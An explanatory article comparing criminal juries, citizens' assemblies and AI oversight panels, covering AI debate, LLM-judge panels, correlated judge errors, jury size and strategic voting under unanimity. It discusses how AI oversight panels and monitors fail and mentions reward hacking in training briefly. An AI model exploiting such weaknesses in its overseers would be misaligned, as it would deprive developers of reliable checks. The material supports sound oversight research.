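# Lessons from legal juries and citizens' assemblies for designing AI oversight panels

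## What do a jury, a citizens' assembly and an AI oversight panel each do?

An AI oversight panel is a group of people, AI models or both that judges the arguments or outputs of AI systems. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, constantly need such judgments to train a model towards better answers, compare it with other models and decide whether a piece of its work is safe to use. A single reviewer may be biased or easy to fool, so some researchers now use several.

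Courts and governments relied on group judgment long before AI existed. A trial jury decides whether an accused person is guilty. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery hear evidence on a public question and recommend a response. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied how such groups vote, argue and fail to reach decisions. Anyone designing an AI oversight panel faces many of the same choices, such as how many members to seat and how many of them must agree. But the three bodies do different jobs, so a lesson from one may not apply to another.

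### One case before a jury

Suppose the US government charges someone with mail theft, one of the typical federal crimes listed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*. The defendant appears in court and enters a plea. If the plea is guilty, there is no trial. Only 2% of US federal criminal cases go to a trial of any kind, compared with 17% in England and Wales, according to law professor Lerner's *The Survival of the Jury* (2025).

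This defendant pleads not guilty and wants a jury. Federal law requires every district court to keep a written plan for drawing jurors at random from a fair cross section of the community, as *Adversarial Selection* (2026) explains. The court summons a group of them, and the judge, sometimes joined by the lawyers, asks whether anyone knows the defendant or a witness, or has another reason they could not be impartial. The judge can dismiss any number of people for these reasons. Each side may then strike a limited number more without giving a reason. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) reports that every US jurisdiction except Arizona allows these strikes. England does not, and Lerner notes that jury selection there takes very little time.

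The remaining jurors, traditionally twelve, swear to decide the case "upon the law and the evidence". Both sides make opening statements, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. What the lawyers say is not evidence. Jurors may not read about the case, visit the scene on their own or discuss the case with anyone, including each other, until the trial is over. After the closing arguments, the judge tells them the law, which requires them to presume the defendant innocent unless the government proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This is their standard of judgment, the criterion a panel applies. The jury decides the facts but not the sentence.

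The jurors then go into a room by themselves to deliberate, or discuss the case before their final vote. A foreperson presides. In a federal criminal case, the decision rule (the number of votes needed for a verdict) is unanimity. According to the handbook, jurors have an obligation to reach a verdict whenever possible, but no juror has to give up an opinion he or she is convinced is correct. A jury that cannot reach the required number of votes is a hung jury, and the government may try the case again.

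Outsiders learn little about jury deliberations, which Lerner calls "largely a black box". English judges long ago refused to accept jurors' sworn accounts of them, partly because they feared that one disgruntled juror could overturn a verdict. The US Supreme Court made an exception in 2017 for accounts of racial or ethnic bias. The jury's decision on the facts is usually final.

### One question before a citizens' assembly

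A city council that cannot decide what to do about cars in the city centre could commission a citizens' assembly. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which the non-profit institute DemocracyNext wrote for governments, describes how to run one. The organisers would choose members by lottery, a method called sortition, and would usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the city's population in traits such as age and education. Unlike in jury selection, no lawyers would be there to remove candidates.

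The members first spend a lot of time learning. They might hear from traffic engineers, shopkeepers and people who depend on a car, and question them all. Then they talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the discussion moving and makes sure quieter members have a chance to speak. They look for common ground, draft proposals and give the council their recommendations. Unlike jurors, they can propose an answer that nobody offered them at the start.

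The council can usually reject the recommendations. In a 2021 survey that DemocracyNext cites, majorities in France, Germany, Britain and Italy thought governments should have to carry out what assemblies recommend. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 733 assemblies and similar bodies between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from urban planning to abortion. Some are confusingly called citizens' juries, though they don't try legal cases.

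### How an AI oversight panel works

In the simplest AI panel, several language models grade another model's answer against written instructions. A model that does this grading is called an AI judge, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes using AI judges as a standard way of evaluating models. Early evaluations usually relied on one large model as the only judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed a panel of smaller models from different developers. Across six datasets, this panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost.

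*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a panel of AI models because it had more AI diagnoses than expert doctors could score. This "LLM Jury" had three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike a legal jury, the models did not deliberate. Each scored every output separately, without being told which model had produced it, and the study used the mean of their scores. When compared with 300 scores from expert panels, the AI jury's scores generally agreed well but were consistently stricter.

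Other panels decide by vote. In *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models handle political information, three AI judges answer yes or no to each question about an output, and the majority answer is used. The committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept code only if every judge approves it. The case for adding judges relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote of independent judges, each right more often than not, becomes more accurate as the group grows. But the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

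People also act as judges in a common training method, where raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer and the developer uses their choices to improve the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, focuses on cases where the model knows more about the task than the raters do. For example, raters may have to judge computer code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. The institute's open questions, most of which would be familiar to a court reformer, include whether to pool several people's ratings, give confident raters more weight, and let raters talk to each other before rating.

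### The debate proposal

One way to help a human rater who is less capable or less informed than the AI systems being judged is AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before the rater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea. In the basic game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins and the other loses.

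Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to think of passports, because each agent has an incentive to point out problems with the other's answer. The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this claim as something to test, and experiments since then have given mixed results.

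They also give a theoretical argument, by analogy with the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the effort needed to solve them. They replace the human with a reasonably fast program, H, that can answer simple questions. On its own, H can settle the problems in a class called P. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence for H to check, H can settle the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify. If an opponent can reply, and the two sides keep taking turns for a number of rounds that grows moderately with the length of the question, H can settle everything in PSPACE, provided both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains both P and NP and is probably much larger.

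For example, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. If the judge gets this small test right, it can catch a lie about a count it could never have done itself, using only that test and some addition and subtraction.

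The only experiment in the 2018 paper used a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

The proposal assumes one human judge. A judge who already believes a falsehood may evaluate arguments by whether the conclusion suits them, and the first remedy the proposal suggests is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. A model trained to predict people's verdicts would also have to judge most debates, because human time was expected to run short. The proposal therefore outlines both kinds of panel but covers neither in much detail. In a follow-up, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered only one individual's values because that problem was already hard enough.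 In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing debate experiments still used a single judge for each case. They tested panels of people, panels of AI models and mixed panels.

Irving and colleagues thought legal argument was a useful comparison for debate, since experts in court explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They also noted that a lawyer must argue for the client, whereas their debaters may choose what to argue and may even argue for the same answer. Experimenters, however, often assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, which makes an experimental debate more like a trial than the original design was.

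### Three bodies compared

| | Criminal jury | Citizens' assembly | AI oversight panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Is this defendant guilty of this charge? | What should we do about this problem? | Is this output or argument correct, safe or within the rules? |
| Source of the standard | The law, as the judge states it | Members' own values, within the question set | The developer's or researcher's instructions |
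| Who supplies the arguments | Opposing lawyers, using witnesses and exhibits | Invited speakers, then the members | AI systems, sometimes on opposing sides |
| Does the verdict bind? | Yes, and it is usually final on the facts | Usually not | Only as far as the developer decides |
| Is the truth ever learned? | Rarely | Often there is no single true answer | In tests, yes; in use, often not |

An AI oversight panel can borrow from either juries or citizens' assemblies. It resembles a jury when it decides whether a program works, but it is closer to an assembly when it decides whether a chatbot should have refused a request. In the second case, its members may disagree about the standard itself.

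The bottom row determines how much anyone can learn from the others. Courts have no independent record of which verdicts were right. New evidence occasionally shows that a conviction was wrong, but nobody routinely checks verdicts, and wrongful acquittals are even less likely to come to light. A researcher can therefore show that one kind of jury convicts more often than another without knowing which is right more often.

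Researchers can test AI judges, and people who judge AI arguments, on questions with known answers. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story whose culprit the researchers knew. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, one true and one false in each pair. They explain in an appendix that they chose this material because the subjects on which people hold the strongest views, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed truth to mark a judge against. Leaving out such subjects is a real drawback. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that tasks involving value judgments or unclear correctness may behave differently from the ones they tested, and those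 are the tasks for which oversight matters most.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about juries comes from mock juries, in which volunteers read or watch a case, often a shortened one, and reach a verdict. The experimenter can run the same case many times and change one thing, such as the number of votes needed to convict. But the volunteers know their verdict won't send anyone to prison, so they may argue less hard or give in sooner.

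A post-trial survey asks real jurors, and sometimes the judge, about a trial that has just ended. The stakes were real, but the researcher controlled nothing about the trial and has to rely on jurors' memories of a heated discussion. Jurors may also refuse to talk, and a federal court can forbid them to reveal how any other juror voted.

Economists prefer a simpler set-up, the laboratory voting experiment. The experimenter might secretly pick one of two jars, let each participant see one ball drawn from it, and pay everyone if the group votes for the right jar. The experimenter knows the right answer for certain and can calculate exactly how strong each person's evidence is. Such experiments are good for testing theories of voting but much less useful for studying persuasion, because seeing a coloured ball doesn't give participants an argument to make.

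AI researchers mostly score judges and panels on benchmark tests, which are sets of questions with known answers. These tests are easy to repeat thousands of times, but an AI judge's training data may already contain the facts being tested. Before hearing any debate, the people in Carro and colleagues' study chose the true statement about 48% of the time, no better than chance. AI judges that the researchers had not primed with a belief chose it about 80% of the time, so some of a model's apparent good judgment may be recall of its training data.

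A finding about juries or assemblies may therefore hold for a panel of people but not for a panel of AI models, or the reverse. Even a panel of people may respond differently when the arguments come from AI systems, which may be more fluent than any lawyer and know far more than the panel. Findings about human beings may not apply to AI models at all. For example, a language model will not be influenced by the wish to go home, as a tired juror may be, but three copies of one model can all misread a sentence in the same way.

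## How many judges should sit, and how independent must they be?

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its conditions in modern form. Every member must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The members must also be independent, which means that learning whether one of them is right gives you no information about whether another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Because the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, it may not apply to a panel that judges questions of value.

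### Nine judges on paper

If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority is five or more. There are 126 ways to pick which five of the nine are right, each with a probability of 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, so exactly five judges are right 17.2% of the time. The same calculation gives 26.7% for six, 26.7% for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for all nine. These five probabilities add up to about 90%.

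Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, including a tendency to be wrong. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right about 38% of the time, which is worse than any one member. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

Some AI judges may do no better than chance at tasks that matter for safety. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests whether models can choose between safety proposals. When Sarah Wang reran it in November 2026, some newer models scored near chance or below it. A score slightly below half could be bad luck, but even a score of exactly half removes the case for a panel, since nine judges guessing at random are no more accurate together than one.

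A judge can also look competent on average and still fail on the cases that matter. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. On 327 proposals that human experts had also rated, models given a standard prompt recognised on average 91% of the proposals the experts considered sound, but only 35% of the unsound ones. Nine independent judges with those accuracy rates, deciding by majority vote, would approve almost every sound proposal but catch only about 17% of the unsound ones, half as many as a single judge. Adding such judges therefore makes a panel worse at stopping bad research.

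A stricter version of the theorem addresses this problem by requiring each judge to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The models in *SoundnessBench* met only half of that condition. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals they caught to 85%, but a score that combines performance on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, evidently because the models also began to reject many sound proposals.

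### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they can all be wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes, such as hearing the same witness, sharing the same concepts and methods, or sitting in the same hot room. If one judge goes wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading and that the others went wrong too. Errors are correlated when several judges make them on the same cases more often than independent judges would.

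A made-up example shows how much damage shared errors can do. Suppose witnesses are honest in 80% of cases, and each judge has an 80% chance of deciding those cases correctly. In the other 20%, a convincing witness is lying, and each judge has only a 30% chance of being right. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time, but here it is right only about 80% of the time. Nine thousand judges would do no better, because the majority would get practically every honest case right and practically every dishonest case wrong.

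The same example shows why the theorem's two conditions, competence and independence, rarely hold together. Over all cases the judges are competent but not independent. Within the cases where the witness lies, their remaining errors may be independent, but the judges aren't competent. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible and defends the more modest one that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones. That conclusion requires judges to be competent more often than not across different kinds of case.

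A simple formula converts correlation into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. To find φ (phi), a researcher scores each judge 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right, then averages the correlations between the scores of every pair of judges. Nine judges count as nine if φ is 0, meaning their mistakes are unrelated, and as one if φ is 1, meaning they make exactly the same mistakes.

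The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. When the votes have correlation φ, they partly repeat each other, and the variance of their average is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)φ. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

In the lying-witness example, φ is about 0.19, so nine judges are worth about 3.6 votes. Under the formula, adding more judges can't raise the effective number of votes above 1/φ, which is a little over five in this example.

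### Nine models, about two votes

Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). The nine models came from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts "The man is asleep". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer.

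The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Putting that into the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more such models could not raise the total above about 2.6. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four add only about 0.2.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Kohli measured how often each model confused each label with the others, separately for easy, medium and hard pairs, and then simulated nine judges with the same error rates who voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so the real panel fell 22 percentage points short. Only 6.8% of that shortfall came from some pairs being hard for everyone.

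Results were similar on three more datasets. Two of them also test reasoning about sentences. In the third, RewardBench, the task is to judge which of two AI answers is better, which is the closest of the four to what an AI oversight panel does.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
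| Other sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the main pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar ability would be expected to be right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous, because they would almost never all agree on a wrong label. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

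More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised accuracy on the main dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights, which nobody could do in practice. Another method estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone and reached 70.7%, worse than a simple majority. Across the four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

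Kohli deliberately took a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so a model may differ from the most popular human label without being wrong. But the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, and the problem doesn't arise on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers. A more serious limitation is that all four tests ask for a choice from a short list, and models that write long critiques of a piece of code might find different faults. The nine models are also older, and newer ones could be more or less alike.

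The panel still beat its average member by more than four points, since the nine models averaged about 67.5% on the main dataset. Kohli explains that Verga and colleagues found panels helpful because a panel can do better than most of its members without beating its best one. A developer may reasonably prefer the panel when they don't know which model is best at a new task. If they have enough correctly labelled examples to find out, they would often do better to use the best model alone.

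### Why twelve jurors?

Courts have argued about panel size for longer, with much less information about who was right. English common law settled on twelve jurors in the fourteenth century. *Juries in flux*, by Parisi and Singh, reports that 28 US states have reduced the size of their juries during the last 125 years. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed Florida to try criminal cases with six jurors.

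The Court reasoned that a jury's size matters only if it changes how well the jury does its job, which includes representing the community, deliberating effectively and finding facts reliably. It concluded that six people could do this as well as twelve, and wrote that "what few experiments have occurred" showed no discernible difference in results.

Those experiments were hardly experiments. In August 2026, twelve professors, including Calabresi and Diamond, filed *Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* with the Court. The brief examined the six publications the Court had cited. One contained a judge's impressions of five-person juries. One reported what a court clerk and three lawyers thought of six-person juries, and another summarised that report. One announced a test that had not yet taken place, and one discussed how much money smaller juries might save. The last did little more than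 repeat somebody's opinion that six jurors might be as deliberative as twelve.

Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the Court unanimously held that five jurors were too few. Justice Blackmun's opinion reviewed many studies of jury size, most of which compared six jurors with twelve and favoured twelve. He used them to reject juries of five but still allowed juries of six. Justice Powell, who objected to this use of statistics, wrote only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere."

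The clearest effect of jury size is on whether minorities get a seat. Suppose 10% of the population belongs to a minority, which could be a racial group or the people who can read computer code, and the court draws jurors at random. The chance that all twelve jurors come from the other 90% is 0.9^12, or 28%, so 72% of juries have at least one member of the minority. That falls to 47% with six jurors and 27% with three, the number of judges on many AI panels.

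Real juries show the same effect. Calabresi and colleagues report a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where Black people made up a quarter of those called for jury selection. No Black member sat on 2.1% of the twelve-person juries, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries. Jury size mattered much more than lawyers' use of strikes to remove potential jurors.

Larger juries also make it easier to dissent, because a dissenter is more likely to have an ally. The psychologist Solomon Asch found that two people could stand up to a majority of any size much better than one person could stand up to three. In *Williams* the Court cited his experiments but assumed that one juror facing five is in the same position as two facing ten, because the proportions are equal. If one person in six holds a certain view, a random jury of twelve will include at least two such people 62% of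 the time, and a random jury of six only 26% of the time. Having an ally matters on a panel that talks before it votes, but not for AI judges that score separately.

The main source on how jury size affects the quality of discussion is a 1997 meta-analysis by Saks and Marti, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Calabresi and colleagues cite it, along with later work, for the findings that larger juries deliberate longer, disagree more vigorously and remember the evidence more accurately. The main advantage of smaller juries was that members shared the speaking time more evenly. Better memory probably matters less for an AI oversight panel than for a jury, because panel members can usually reread the arguments.

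Larger juries are also more predictable. If everyone in a community heard the same civil case and named a sum for damages, more than two-thirds of twelve-person juries would award close to the community's average, but only half of six-person juries would. The smaller juries would also be four times as likely to award an extremely high or low amount. A developer who wants similar outputs to receive similar verdicts has the same reason to prefer a larger human panel.

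None of this proves that twelve jurors are right more often than six. The brief measures how sound a verdict is by how close it comes to what the whole community would have decided, and the whole community could be wrong. The brief is also advocacy. Saks and several other signatories rely on their own research, and Smith and Saks had already argued for the same result in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*. The calculations about representation are still hard to dispute.

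The best size may also depend on how many members must agree. In *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020) built a mathematical model that weighs wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and hung juries. They found that either a large jury with a non-unanimous rule or a small jury with a unanimous one gives the most accurate verdicts while keeping juries able to decide. This may be because, under a unanimous rule, each extra juror is another person who can block a verdict. If each juror has a 10% chance of opposing a correct conviction, 72% of twelve-person juries will start with at least one opponent, compared with 47% of six-person juries.

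### *Kian v. Florida*

The Supreme Court may soon change the minimum jury size. On June 15, 2026, it agreed to hear the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of practising with a suspended licence. Kian argues that the Constitution entitles anyone on trial for a serious felony to a jury of twelve. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* that Florida uses six jurors in every criminal case that doesn't involve the death penalty, and that five other states use six in some trials.

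As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026). The docket schedules the argument for January 13, 2027, and the federal government will take part. Lerner and Parisi have each filed a brief.

The decision may depend little on jury research. Kian's lawyers say that in 1791, when the states ratified the right to a jury trial, a jury could only have meant twelve people. They add that the Constitution doesn't let judges adapt the right to "latter-day social science views". According to Sherman, Florida's attorney general replies that *Williams* was correct and that overruling it would put thousands of convictions at risk. If Kian wins on the historical argument, American juries will get larger, but the Court won't have decided whether larger juries are more accurate.

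### Adding people and adding copies

Extra copies of a language model don't add the differences in upbringing, job and prejudices that extra jurors do. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its copies have a φ of 1, and a hundred of their votes give no more information than one.

Developers can make a model's answers vary from one run to the next, but taking a majority vote across those runs is of limited help. If the model grades a particular answer correctly in 60% of runs, a majority of nine runs will be correct about 73% of the time. But if it grades another answer correctly in only 40% of runs, the majority will be correct about 27% of the time. Repetition reduces random variation in the verdict but not the model's bias, so a developer could easily mistake the panel's greater consistency for greater accuracy.

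Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model, but their errors are still correlated. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's and Google's models. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A likely reason is that companies train their models in similar ways.

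People seem to do better. Kohli gives human panels 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes on the three sentence datasets, about twice the figures for models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten of the human annotators' labels at random for each item and treating them as the votes of ten interchangeable people. Because this method doesn't track particular people across items, it can't reveal groups of annotators who habitually make the same mistakes. The annotators' own majority also defined the right answer. The comparison is between ten people and nine models, but this makes little difference because, by the formula, nine people would still be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes.

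If the estimates are roughly right, they imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people. A hundred such people would be equivalent to between six and eleven independent votes, depending on the dataset. A hundred models as similar as Kohli's would be equivalent to three at most. Large human panels would therefore keep gaining from extra members after AI panels had stopped, but using a hundred people for each decision would cost too much for most AI oversight.

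The human advantage could shrink when people judge arguments from an AI system. Kohli's annotators read short sentences that nobody had written to deceive them. Panel members who hear a persuasive but false argument share a cause of error, like the judges with the lying witness, and adding more members won't remove it. Before paying for more seats, a designer could measure φ for such a panel by giving it debates with known answers.

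The same measurement can help designers of AI panels decide which model to add or remove. Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn, and in six cases the panel became more accurate. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other members, improved accuracy by 1.3 points, though the true gain could be close to zero. Removing Meta's Llama 4 Scout made the panel worse. Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini on its own, but its mistakes were less like the other judges'.

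## Does a unanimity rule prevent wrong verdicts in theory and in the laboratory?

After choosing the judges, a designer must decide how many have to agree. Requiring unanimity seems safest when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A jury that must be unanimous can convict an innocent person only if every juror votes wrongly, which should be rare. The unanimous AI committees that check code in *Vibe Coding on Trial* rely on the same idea.

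A unanimity rule protects innocent defendants if jurors vote sincerely, meaning that each follows their own evidence. Suppose nine jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that all nine vote to convict an innocent defendant is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 51,000. But the probability that they all vote to convict a guilty defendant is only 0.7⁹, or 4%, so if one vote to acquit is enough for an acquittal, 96% of guilty defendants go free. A simple majority would convict about 10% of innocent defendants and acquit about 10% of guilty ones.

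In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule can produce more wrongful convictions as well as more wrongful acquittals, even though it seems to trade fewer of the first for more of the second.

### Why a juror might vote against her own evidence

In their model, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which represents their impression of the trial and is correct with probability p. All the jurors share a threshold of doubt, q, and prefer to convict if the probability of guilt is above it. They consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad if q is 0.5, and a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal if q is 0.9. The jurors vote once, without talking, and a single vote to acquit sets the defendant free.

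Under a unanimity rule, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror with an innocent signal affects the verdict only if the other eight all vote to convict. She should therefore assume they do when deciding how to vote. If they are voting sincerely, all eight have guilty signals. Her innocent signal cancels one of these, and the remaining seven make guilt (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377, times as likely as innocence. The probability of guilt is then 99.7%, so she should vote to convict.

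This juror is voting strategically. She wants the right verdict as much as a sincere juror does, but she votes against her own evidence because of what her vote would imply if it decided the outcome.

But if every juror always voted to convict, she would learn nothing from eight votes to convict, and she should trust her own signal and acquit. In the stable outcome, which lies between these extremes, jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and jurors with innocent signals do so with some probability, s. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, which means no juror could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

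To find s, let G be the probability that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, and let I be the probability that a juror votes to convict an innocent one. G is p + (1 − p)s, because a juror either gets a correct guilty signal or gets a wrong innocent signal and votes to convict anyway. By the same reasoning, I is (1 − p) + ps. With nine jurors, someone with an innocent signal is indifferent between the two votes when:

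(1 − q)(1 − p)G⁸ = qpI⁸

The left side is the possibility that her signal is wrong and the other eight are right to convict, weighted by the harm of freeing a guilty person. The right side is the possibility that her signal is right and the other eight are wrong, weighted by the harm of convicting an innocent person.

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the equation becomes 0.3(0.7 + 0.3s)⁸ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7s)⁸, which gives s = 0.766. Jurors with an innocent signal therefore vote to convict about 77% of the time. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.836, so the jury convicts about 20% of innocent defendants (0.836⁹). For a guilty defendant the probability is 0.930, so the jury convicts about 52% of guilty defendants (0.930⁹) and acquits 48%. The unanimous jury makes twice as many wrongful convictions as a majority-rule jury that votes sincerely, and almost five times as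 many wrongful acquittals.

Adding jurors doesn't solve the problem. A jury of twelve would convict about 21% of innocent defendants, and an enormous jury would convict about 23%. As the jury grows, jurors with innocent signals become more willing to convict, which cancels the protection of the extra votes. If conviction requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, such as two-thirds, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both become rarer as the jury grows.

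The example is less alarming if jurors take reasonable doubt seriously. When q is 0.9, only 36% of jurors with innocent signals vote to convict. The unanimous jury then convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants, though it acquits 85% of guilty ones. Under a rule requiring six votes out of nine, these jurors would have no reason to vote against their signals, and the jury would convict 2.5% of innocent defendants and acquit 27% of guilty ones. Unanimity therefore still protects the innocent better than the six-vote rule in this case, but it acquits many more guilty defendants.

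### Straw polls and hung juries

In a real trial, unlike in the model, jurors talk before they vote, and one vote to acquit usually produces a hung jury rather than an acquittal. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each of these features to the model. He found that in both versions sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

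He modeled discussion as a straw poll, a practice vote that doesn't count. Suppose all nine jurors honestly report their signals in the poll, so they all know how many point to guilt. If q is 0.5, they all want to convict when at least five signals point to guilt, and they all vote that way. The formal rule is still unanimity, but the jury makes the same mistakes as a sincere majority would. If q is 0.9, they need at least six signals to want to convict.

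| Nine jurors, signals right 70% of the time | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, sincere votes | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 0.002% | 96% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes, q = 0.5 | 20% | 48% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes, q = 0.9 | 0.5% | 85% |
| Unanimity after an honest straw poll, q = 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity after an honest straw poll, q = 0.9 | 2.5% | 27% |

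With the higher threshold, the straw poll increases wrongful convictions from 0.5% to 2.5%. That risk of convicting an innocent person is acceptable by the jurors' own standard, and the poll lets them convict many more guilty people.

Hung juries change the calculation in a different way. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when the other eight all agree, because voting against them hangs the jury. If everyone votes sincerely and her signal points to innocence, the other eight are about 2.3 times as likely to agree on acquittal as on conviction. As long as a mistrial is about equally bad in either case, she should follow her signal.

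But a jury that used this method without talking would rarely reach a verdict. In the nine-juror example, all the signals agree in only 4% of trials, so a court would need about 25 trials on average to get one verdict. Only about one in 2,000 of these verdicts would be wrong. For an AI panel, retrying a case with fresh judges may take few resources, but the verdicts would lose this reliability if the fresh judges shared the first panel's errors.

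A straw poll needs only one trial, but it works only if people answer honestly. According to *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), Coughlan found that jurors in his model answer honestly only when their preferences are close enough. An example with four jurors, which Gerardi and Yariv use for another purpose, shows why. Each juror's signal is right 75% of the time. Two jurors will convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the other two only if it is above 60%.

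If exactly two of the four signals are guilty, the probability of guilt is 50%, and the jurors disagree about whether to convict. A juror with the lower threshold who has an innocent signal can report it as guilty, making two guilty signals look like three. The cautious jurors then believe the probability of guilt is 90% and vote to convict, as she wanted. If the others are honest, this lie can help her and never hurts her.

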